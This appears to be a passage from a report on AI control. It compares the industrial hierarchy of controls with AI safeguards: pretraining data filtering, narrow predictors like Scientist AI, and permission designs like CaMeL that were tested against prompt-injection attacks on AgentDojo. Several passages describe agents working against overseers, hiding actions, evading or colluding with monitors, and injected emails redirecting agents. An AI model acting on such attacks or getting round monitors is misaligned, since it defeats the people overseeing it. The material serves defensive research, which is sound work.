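The argument for structural limits has so far been theoretical. Factories and hospitals have used the hierarchy of controls for decades, so their accident records should show whether measures near the top of the hierarchy prevent more harm than those near the bottom.

### A ranking based on judgment

Safety professionals originally based the ranking on experience and on the plausible idea that measures work better when they don't depend on people, rather than on research. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* traces the ranking to a "safety decision hierarchy" that the safety writer Manuele set out, and notes that it has attracted little scientific interest.

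Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) point out in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* that the levels reflect the "presumed" effectiveness of each kind of measure. Researchers who use the ranking often make the same presumption. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, for example, sorts hospital measures by their "assumed" potential to reduce risk, though it also calculates how far each one reduced errors. A study that only counts how many "strong" and "weak" measures an organization has adopted can't show that the strong ones work better.

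Safety guidance also allows for controls from the lower levels of the hierarchy. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) summarizes a white paper from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists. The white paper keeps the usual order but recommends combining several controls when a redesign would take too long. NIOSH likewise accepts that the two lowest levels can be effective.

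### A hundred workplace studies

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) tested the ranking against measured results. The researchers' searches, which ended in July 2015, returned about 60,000 references, and they read 485 in full. To be included, a study had to evaluate a safety measure and count injuries or a close stand-in, such as unsafe behavior. They left out 94 single-group studies because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate a measure's effect from ordinary variation.

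That left 100 studies covering 120 safety measures. Sixteen were randomized trials. Another 30 compared groups with and without the measure, before and after it was introduced. The other 54 tracked injuries over a longer series of measurements. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality.

They report most effects as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference. When injuries are uncommon, a ratio of 0.6 means roughly 40% fewer injuries. The table gives their results for roughly the first year after each measure. If the 95% interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

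| Measure | Type of study | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Controlled, not randomized | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Engineering controls | Randomized | 0.72 | 0.29–1.83 |
| Combined measures for individuals and organizations | Controlled, not randomized | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |
| Combined measures for individuals and organizations | Randomized | 0.88 | 0.67–1.17 |
| Group discussion and counseling | Randomized | 0.67 | 0.38–1.21 |
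| Teaching | Controlled, not randomized | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Physical training | Controlled, not randomized | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, in line with the hierarchy. Training alone did poorly. For instance, a program that taught safe lifting to about 4,000 US postal workers did not reduce injuries (1.11, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.37).

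The figure of 0.28 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only two comparisons. One tested a safer box cutter for young workers (0.51), and the other tested redesigned bins for used needles and blades (0.18). The 0.18 counts only injuries associated with the bins. For sharps injuries of all kinds, the figure was 0.85. Using 0.85 instead would raise the combined estimate from 0.28 to about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction in injuries rather than 72%. Both estimates are legitimate, since the redesign prevented most bin-related injuries but these were a small part of all sharps injuries.

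Comparisons within one industry are more persuasive. West Virginia loggers who replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines for some of their most dangerous work had far fewer injuries than the rest of the state's industry (0.27). A separate program for the state's loggers offered eight hours of training to company representatives, along with site visits and incentives, and had no measurable effect (1.00). The difference is large, although the training program's interval is wide (0.44 to 2.27) and companies that can afford the machines may also be safer in other ways.

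Among US house builders, injuries per hour of nail gun use fell by 43% over four years as both training and a safer trigger spread. In every year, the trigger contributed more to the reduction than the training did.

This evidence supports only a coarse version of the hierarchy. Dyreborg and colleagues count elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so their results can't show whether removing a hazard works better than putting a barrier around it. They found only two studies of administrative controls such as new procedures, too few to judge. They also class double surgical gloves and a new firefighters' uniform as engineering controls, although NIOSH would call both protective equipment, the lowest level of the hierarchy. Both worked well, with ratios of 0.33 for punctured gloves and 0.36 for leg burns, so some of the evidence for engineering controls comes from protective equipment.

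More recent research has not filled these gaps. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Only four focused on technology and engineering, compared with 12 on education and training. Most of the reviews that graded their underlying studies rated them poor to moderate, and several warned that small or badly designed studies tend to exaggerate effects.

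### Safer needles, with and without the old ones

Needlestick injuries are among the better-measured hazards in the Dyreborg review. A health worker pricked by a used needle can catch hepatitis or HIV. Safety-engineered devices cover the needle after use or, like some intravenous systems, avoid needles.

In one case, staff learned to use the safety devices and managers then removed the conventional needles. Injuries fell by 51%, with an interval of 44% to 57%. Elsewhere, the same approach, applied only to the winged needles used for drawing blood, cut injuries by 80%, though there were fewer cases. An 800-bed hospital in Texas also introduced safety syringes and needleless systems but left the older devices within reach, and its injuries fell by only 22%.

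Dyreborg and colleagues describe the difference as one of "decision-to-use". A safer needle in a drawer next to the old kind protects only the nurses who choose it, which makes the measure partly administrative. A company creates the same problem if it gives its engineers a restricted credential for the coding agent but leaves the unrestricted one active, because an engineer in a hurry will use the one that always works.

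The comparison between the hospitals is only suggestive, because they differed in other ways besides their drawers. When Dyreborg and colleagues pooled studies that followed injuries over time, engineering controls that required a decision from workers did about as well (pooled ratio 0.55) as automatic controls, which required none (0.58). The reviewers still read these results as favoring automatic controls, apparently because the interval for those controls is narrower and excludes 1. The controlled studies give stronger support, with a pooled ratio of 0.31 for automatic controls.

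A randomized trial gives even weaker support for safety needles. Wards that received them had 28% fewer injuries than the comparison wards, and wards that held a one-hour discussion of needlestick injuries had 55% fewer. Neither result was statistically clear, so the trial does not show that discussion works better than equipment. The case for safety needles therefore depends heavily on studies without random assignment.

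National figures provide some further support. After a US law from 2000 required safer devices, needlestick injuries fell by about a third (ratio 0.68, interval 0.66 to 0.70). Dyreborg and colleagues call this the clearest result among the laws they examined. By contrast, they found no convincing effect from a rule requiring training for surface miners.

Injury counts miss any injury that people don't report, much as monitors can miss misbehavior. After one US hospital system introduced equipment for lifting patients, reported injuries at its community hospital fell by 44%, but staff were hardly using the equipment. At about the same time, the system had begun charging each clinical unit for its own injuries, which gave units a reason not to report them. Dyreborg and colleagues think the charges explain the fall better than the equipment does.

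### From forcing functions to training

Hospitals also use the hierarchy to choose measures that protect patients. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* describes a common version with three tiers: elimination or substitution, design controls (another name for engineering controls), and administrative measures such as training.

Forcing functions, which make the next step impossible until some condition is met, belong to the middle tier. Liberati and colleagues give the example of prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. Nobody can forget the check, though a pharmacist can still do it carelessly. A pop-up overdose warning ranks lower in practice, even when hospitals class it as a design control, because a busy doctor can dismiss it.

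Removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards is a standard example of elimination. Patients often need potassium, but injecting the undiluted solution can stop the heart, and its vials can look like those of harmless fluids. Many hospitals keep the concentrate in the pharmacy and supply wards with bags of diluted solution, so a nurse on the ward can't pick up a vial of concentrate by mistake.

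Fatal mix-ups are so rare that one hospital could remove the vials and see no change in its death count for years. The case for removal therefore rests more on how the accident happens than on a measured effect like the one for needles. The hazard also remains in the pharmacy and in any unit that keeps its own emergency supply, so a ward that can borrow a vial from the unit next door has not fully eliminated it.

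Liberati and colleagues studied which safety measures clinical teams freely choose. Teams at four British hospitals, trained to search for hazards before anyone was hurt, planned 42 measures. Of these, 35 were administrative, such as reorganizing the ward or training nurses to recognize sepsis. Six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution, which replaced various devices for preventing blood clots with a standard pump.

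Liberati and colleagues suspect that the ranking suits hospitals badly, though another reading is that the teams chose badly. The ranking classes both a lecture and a realistic group simulation as "weak", and it doesn't account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff don't know a procedure, training may help more than new equipment. A measure's success also depends on whether managers and senior clinicians support it.

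The objection is reasonable, but Liberati and colleagues sorted the 42 measures without measuring how much harm each prevented, so their results can't show that the administrative ones worked. The sorting also took some judgment, since the two researchers who did it initially disagreed about one measure in seven.

Their point about fit does apply to the coding agent. Human review ranks below network isolation, but of the two, only review can catch a flaw planted in the delivered code.

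### Memory-safe code in Android

Many of the most serious security flaws in Android, Google's operating system for phones, used to be memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Attackers can use some of these flaws to take control of a device. In older languages such as C and C++, it is up to programmers to avoid them, but memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

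For decades, developers usually looked for memory-safety flaws one at a time through testing and code review, a form of detection that misses some. Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. This is substitution, because the new code does the same job in a language that prevents most of these flaws, so nobody has to find them.

The security company ThreatDown reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, a drop of 62%. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Google (2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The company's figures also show that new memory-unsafe code declined over the same period, as would be expected if the change of language caused the drop in flaws.

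The number of these flaws also fell up to 2022, so the falling share did not simply reflect people finding more flaws of other kinds. However, there was no comparison version of Android that kept using C++ for new code, and Google strengthened its other defenses during the same years. The counts also include only flaws that somebody found. Even so, the size of the drop and the clear mechanism make this one of the better demonstrations that substitution can do what detection could not.

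Substituting Rust still leaves a small risk, because programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe" and do things there that the language normally forbids. The Hacker News (2025) describes a serious memory-safety flaw that Google found in such a section of an image-processing component. Google fixed it before any public release. Its engineers also worked out that an attacker could not have exploited it, because Android's hardened memory allocator, the software that gives programs memory, would have blocked the attack whether or not anyone had noticed the flaw.

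### Evidence against a strict ranking

Substitution can go badly wrong when nobody checks the replacement for dangers of its own, a problem safety specialists call regrettable substitution. In the 1990s, some makers of brake cleaner replaced chlorinated solvents with hexane, which can damage nerves. Several car mechanics in California who worked with the new products developed numbness and weakness in their hands and feet.

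Risk can also move to other people or places. If a hospital keeps potassium concentrate in the pharmacy, pharmacy staff have to dilute it, and a mistake in one batch could reach several patients. The change is probably still safer overall, because pharmacists work with fewer interruptions and can check each batch, but a hospital that counts only errors on the wards would overstate the benefit. A software company would make the same mistake if it moved a release key from its agent to an automated deployment service and then counted only what the agent could do directly. The bins for used needles are a reason to count all the harm, including harm outside the part of the system that changed.

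Measures from the bottom of the hierarchy sometimes work very well. At one Norwegian metalworking business, managers made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later. Protective equipment backed by an administrative rule had achieved more than most of the engineering controls in the Dyreborg review. It worked because a supervisor can easily see whether someone is wearing eye protection, and because the workers wanted to keep their jobs. A company can't count on either condition with an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

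*Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* found another exception to the hierarchy. Cooling the surroundings protected workers from heat best, as the hierarchy would predict, but cooling clothing came second, although it counts as protective equipment. Many of the most effective measures also cost too much for most employers. The hierarchy doesn't account for this, because it ranks measures by how well they are supposed to work once installed.

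Combinations of measures produced some of the largest effects in the Dyreborg review. After one hospital introduced safer devices, better disposal and new workplace rules together, its needlestick injuries fell by about 70% and stayed down for six years. New blood-drawing equipment, combined with training and posters, cut accidents by about 90% within six months in another case. *Occupational health and safety in the wake of COVID-19* reports that Indian workplaces with several layers of protection had less transmission than those relying on individual precautions, though workplaces that adopt many measures may be more careful in general.

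Every controlled study that combined measures for individuals with measures for organizations included at least one engineering control. Combinations aimed only at individuals, such as education plus coaching, had little or no effect. The engineering controls may therefore have produced most of the benefit, but the results are equally compatible with training being necessary for those controls to succeed, since the hospitals that took away the old needles had first taught staff to use the new ones.

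### Hazards that adapt

An agent working against its overseers might respond to a safeguard by looking for another way to cause harm, unlike a used needle with a cover on it. There is little workplace evidence on hazards that can adapt. Only four of the 120 measures in the Dyreborg review addressed assault or violence.

Their results were mixed. Small liquor stores that improved their lighting and changed how they handled cash had fewer robberies than stores that did not take part, and those that followed more of the advice did better. A randomized trial of a similar program, which let businesses choose which recommendations to adopt, found no clear effect (0.88, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.17). After a US law required hospitals to guard against violence, assaults on staff fell by about half in emergency departments but did not clearly change in psychiatric units. "Supermax" prisons, which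 isolate prisoners almost completely, are an extreme engineering control, and researchers did not find enough benefit to officers' safety to justify their use.

Better lighting at one store can also send robbers to the store across the street. Comparing the two stores then makes the lighting look more effective than it is, because the lighting moved a robbery instead of preventing one.

The percentages from factories and hospitals therefore don't carry over to an agent that chooses among the routes open to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coding agent has five routes to the customer database, each equally likely to cause an accidental leak and each able to expose the same data. Closing four would prevent 80% of the accidental leaks but might not prevent any deliberate ones, since the agent can use the fifth. The largest *h*(*a*) in the earlier bound stays the same because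 the fifth route exposes the same data.

The poor record of safety training for workers doesn't transfer directly to AI models either. Training changes a model itself far more than a lecture changes a worker, so its effects need to be measured separately. The finding about old needles does carry over, because the company's own engineers are ordinary workers under time pressure. A restriction they can bypass for convenience will probably do less than one they can't.

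Android is the closest of these cases to AI control because its attackers adapt. They can turn to other kinds of flaw, and the falling share of memory-safety flaws does not measure how often they succeed in doing so. But the change of language closed off many routes at once, including ones that nobody had discovered. For the coding agent, the equivalent is to remove something that all five routes require. If that is a database credential, deleting it also closes any other route that depends on it, including routes the company has not thought of.

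## Experiments on removing or replacing dangerous abilities

Removing an ability from a model could close every route to misuse that depends on it, much as revoking a credential does. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen is of little help to someone trying to make one, even if monitoring fails. But an ability is harder to remove than a credential because nobody can locate where the model stores it. Developers have to use training instead, and since 2025 several groups have measured how well this works.

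### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of examples, a process called fine-tuning, to make it useful and well behaved.

Refusal training, which belongs to this later stage, rewards the model for declining dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place. When UK and US evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 2026, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

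Unlearning is also done after pretraining, but it tries to remove the knowledge itself. One common method changes the model so that text on the forbidden topic produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then does badly on tests of the topic, but a little fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has created it.

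Filtering acts earlier, by removing text the model would have learned from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for filtering out dangerous biology. The researchers first listed terms common in discussions of the subject. A simple program searched every document and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, could then score the rest, and the researchers discarded documents above a chosen score. Finally, they trained a model from scratch on what was left, repeating some text to keep the total amount the same. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection had more than 400 million documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

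A filter is also a detector, and it makes mistakes. But it screens fixed documents rather than an agent that may behave differently when watched, and it runs before any agent exists. Losing some harmless documents also does less damage than stopping an agent's honest work, so developers can err toward filtering too much. In the hierarchy of controls, filtering is an attempt at elimination, while unlearning is closer to a barrier around knowledge the model still has.

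### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The strictest filter skipped the scoring step and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard set of questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped any question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The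 filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining. This is useful for a company that adapts a bought model to its own code, because the adaptation could otherwise restore something the supplier had suppressed.

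Ten thousand steps is still not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would take about $50 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create.

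Retraining is mainly a danger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An agent on a company's servers can retrain itself only if it can access both its own weights and the hardware to train them, and a structural limit can block that access.

Information in the prompt is a bigger problem for agents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, even though they had not learned the subject in pretraining. Adding one of the later safeguards made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of safeguards remained effective once the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on the subject. An agent that can look up the subject recovers much of the ability, so filtering its training data achieves little unless the company also controls what the agent can read, for instance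 by replacing the live internet with a stored copy that leaves out the same material.

O'Brien and colleagues see an opportunity in this weakness, because a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. Staff could grant access for one task and revoke it afterwards.

### Anthropic's result and the 2026 experiments

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on questions about the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They did not test whether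 fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

The Anthropic team also found that a filter's accuracy on sample documents did not reliably predict its effect on a model. The most accurate of the six kinds they built took too much computation to run on all the text, so they used it as a second check after a simpler filter. The combination slightly raised the dangerous scores instead of lowering them. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the sample documents, which AI models had written, differed from real ones. People who test monitors on staged sabotage face the same problem, since it may differ from real sabotage.

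Experiments in 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are far larger.

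Filtering's advantage over unlearning was less consistent. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after unlearning, but only about 1.5 times as much after whole-document filtering. The tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for whole-document filtering may therefore depend on the subject, the model or the test.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Restoring the medical ability of their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much, but still only about one ten-thousandth of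 the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks. Larger models lost more of their ability with viruses, but restoring it cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

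### Kimi K3.1 Pro

All of these experiments used small models, and most dealt with factual knowledge. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce a practical skill, hacking, in a much stronger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of its new open-weight model to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. For comparison, Moonshot also had a version trained with that material left in. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, this version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

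The cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could hinder an attacker who has to break into one particular system. They do much less to limit the worst action available to an agent, because an agent with many flaws to choose from needs only one it can exploit.

The released model was still good at coding. It scored 65.7% on a coding test, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though this doesn't show how much coding skill the cuts removed. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so if Moonshot made its cuts only in the later training, whatever K3 had learned about hacking would have carried over.

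### How an ability survives

Stray text is one explanation. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. A few of those documents included scraps of French, such as a quoted saying, and the model learned basic French from them. A filter that judges whole documents will either miss such scraps or remove a lot of harmless text to catch them.

Hacking is harder to isolate because it relies on ordinary programming knowledge. Understanding how a program handles memory helps someone find a flaw in it, whether they want to fix the flaw or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which overlaps so closely with cyber defense. It is also unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Developers train models by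 rewarding them for completing programming tasks, so a model could learn to exploit flaws without reading about an attack.

Filtering seems to work least well against behavioral tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

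That distinction matters for a proposal by Chen and colleagues to filter training data to remove research on how AI models could deceive their developers or sabotage work. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this filtering would do little to make a model honest, but it could still keep the model from learning in detail how monitors work, which is the kind of precise knowledge that filtering removes best.

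A dangerous ability can also survive when average performance falls. In the largest filtered protein model that Maiwald and colleagues analyzed by virus family, one family accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in sequence-prediction performance. On a separate task, predicting the effects of mutations, performance on some families hardly changed. A company that relies on a model lacking an ability therefore has to test for that specific ability, and even a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out.

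Outsiders usually can't check the training data instead. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big AI companies could do this filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from an open-weight model's training data. For most models, a company that buys a coding agent can rely only on its own tests and what the supplier tells it.

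### Giving the job to something else

If a company can't remove a dangerous ability from a model, it may be able to use an ordinary program instead. Such programs are enough for a lot of routine work, such as renaming a function throughout a codebase or making its formatting consistent, and staff can inspect every rule the programs follow.

Other jobs need a model, but perhaps only one that handles a single kind of task. Maiwald and colleagues point out that even narrow models can be dangerous: protein models are much smaller than leading general-purpose systems, yet could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Replacing a general-purpose model with a narrow one could therefore be another regrettable substitution. They also describe training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model that developers can delete before release. One training run then produces a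 complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A software company could give its security team the complete model and use the reduced one for everyday coding.

### Scientist AI

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the agent with a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this system Scientist AI and recommends it both as a research assistant and as a guardrail for other AI agents. LawZero, whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Their system would estimate how likely a statement such as "this patch will interrupt the payment service"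 is to be true, and explain its reasoning.

The designers rely on two features of the training to keep the system from acquiring goals. First, they label human writing by its source. The system learns from statements such as "the company said that its product was safe", which is true whether or not the product is safe, and it has to work out separately whether the claim itself is true. The designers hope this will let it understand people's aims without imitating them. Second, they never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A model rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to manipulate them, but this system would gain nothing in training by influencing anyone.

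*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. Training begins from random settings, and a harmful plan would require many coordinated errors, which very few of the possible predictors would make. Let *f* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group with a similar level of training error, and let *c* be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *c* × *f*. For example, with invented figures of one in a billion for *f* and 1,000 for *c*, the probability would be at most one in a million.

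Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. The theorem covers harms that need many prediction errors or very large ones, so it might not cover mistakenly approving one subtle flaw in the company's code. It also doesn't cover prompt injection or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

The main objection comes from excluding agents. The company wants working code, and probabilities alone don't provide it. Suppose a program queries the predictor for the change most likely to make the tests pass, makes that change, runs the tests and repeats the process. The predictor only answers queries, but the loop pursues a goal, perhaps by means that nobody intended. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that the software around a language model can easily give it goals. Even a single answer could be a plan for someone to carry out. *Some thoughts on Bengio's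 Scientist AI* gives the example of asking the system how to cure cancer and getting instructions that include building an AI agent to do it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can use the predictor as part of an agent, but reply that the agency would then be in separate software, which people can read and audit and which would have to check its actions with the predictor first. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of installing a software patch. The surrounding software proposes the patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that it will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Another part of the system compares those estimates with limits that people have set, and can then allow the patch, withhold it or ask for human approval.

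This largely answers the worry that a monitor might collude with the agent it watches, since a predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to hide the agent's misbehavior. But the predictor would still be a monitor that judges each action and can be wrong. The software around it may also be less readable than the reply suggests. If that software relies on another model to write its plans, that model's aims are as hard to inspect as before. Lu and Bengio do not expect the predictor to be enough and would also limit tools, permissions and network access.

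Scientist AI is also still being designed. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labeling of sources must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. If the system works, it could replace an agent in jobs that only require a prediction, such as estimating whether a patch is safe. The company would still need a code-generating system to write the patch.

### What a coding agent can do without

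The company can decide what knowledge to remove by asking whether the agent's work would suffer without it. A coding agent doesn't need to know how to make pathogens or chemical weapons, and the experiments suggest that filtering out such knowledge does little harm to its other abilities. It also doesn't need to know how the company's monitors work, so the company can keep descriptions of them out of the files the agent can read. A drug company would find it harder to do without the biology knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their models' performance fell far more on biology questions than on general ones.

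An agent that builds web pages rarely needs to write a working exploit, and Moonshot's result suggests that developers can reduce a model's skill at attacking software and still have a strong programmer. They can't reduce it very far by filtering alone. The company's security team may need the full skill to test its defenses, but it can use a separate agent for that work, in a more restricted environment.

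The agent has to keep the ability to read and change code, even though it could use that ability to plant a flaw. The harm such a flaw could do depends on what the agent has permission to access and where its code will run.

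## Experiments on agents with restricted permissions

Researchers have tested permission limits mainly against prompt injection. In a typical test, the agent is doing another task when it reads an email in which an outsider has hidden an instruction, and the researchers see whether the agent follows it. Prompt injection suits these tests because designers can assume that the injection will fool the model and ask what the model could then do. The attacks also take little effort to stage, and a program can check whether each one worked.

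### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office (with email, calendar and files), a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 tasks include booking a hotel and paying a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as moving money to the attacker's account, and pairing tasks with these goals gives 629 attack cases. A later version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), so percentages from different versions are not strictly comparable.

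The benchmark's two main measures are task completion, the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes correctly, and attack success, the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Ordinary code calculates both by inspecting the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards, because an AI judge might be misled by the same injection as the agent. Neither measure is very informative alone, since an agent that refuses every request stops every attack but completes no tasks.

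The standard attacks use fixed wording, which can make a defense look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite these attacks, telling it only whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, had stopped every standard attack on an agent built on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. PIGuard also cut task completion by a quarter to a half because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. Rewording is much less effective against a design that relies on where text came from, because it doesn't change the source.

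### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on software developer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in recent messages and send Bob the project plan. Following the account that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, the system would proceed like this:

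1. A planning model reads the request, but not the messages, and turns it into a short program. The program fetches the messages, has a second model extract Bob's address, and sends the project plan to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts the program and fetches the messages.
3. The second model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
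4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the action and the tags and then allows or refuses the action.

Suppose that one of the messages comes from an attacker and asks for the project plan to be sent to a stranger. The second model may well follow this instruction, but it can't send the document itself. It also can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the second model read the messages. It can only return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter then blocks the send because the stranger is not among the people who may read the document, and no part of the system has to recognize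 the message as an attack.

The attacker could still do some harm. They could supply the address of someone else who is allowed to read the document. If the task were to summarize the messages, they could get a false statement into the summary.

In independent tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but fails to complete many tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, a less restrictive design, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup, which may have caused some of the failures. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses and that it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models they tried.

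By itself, zero successes in 629 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it should stop differently worded attacks for the same reason it stopped these. The test mainly shows that the programmers implemented the design correctly.

CaMeL needs its policy checks as well as the separation between its two models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without those checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models tested. With them, every attack failed, but task completion fell by half. Their own agent, which tracks the origin of data differently, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. These results cover only banking tasks, but they suggest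 that better engineering could recover some of the task completion that CaMeL loses with its checks on.

A guarantee for one agent also doesn't automatically extend to a team. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo so that agents delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. A protocol that keeps instructions and outside data in separate channels during each handover reduced the rate to 0.0%. Agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, though the loss tended to shrink with more capable models.

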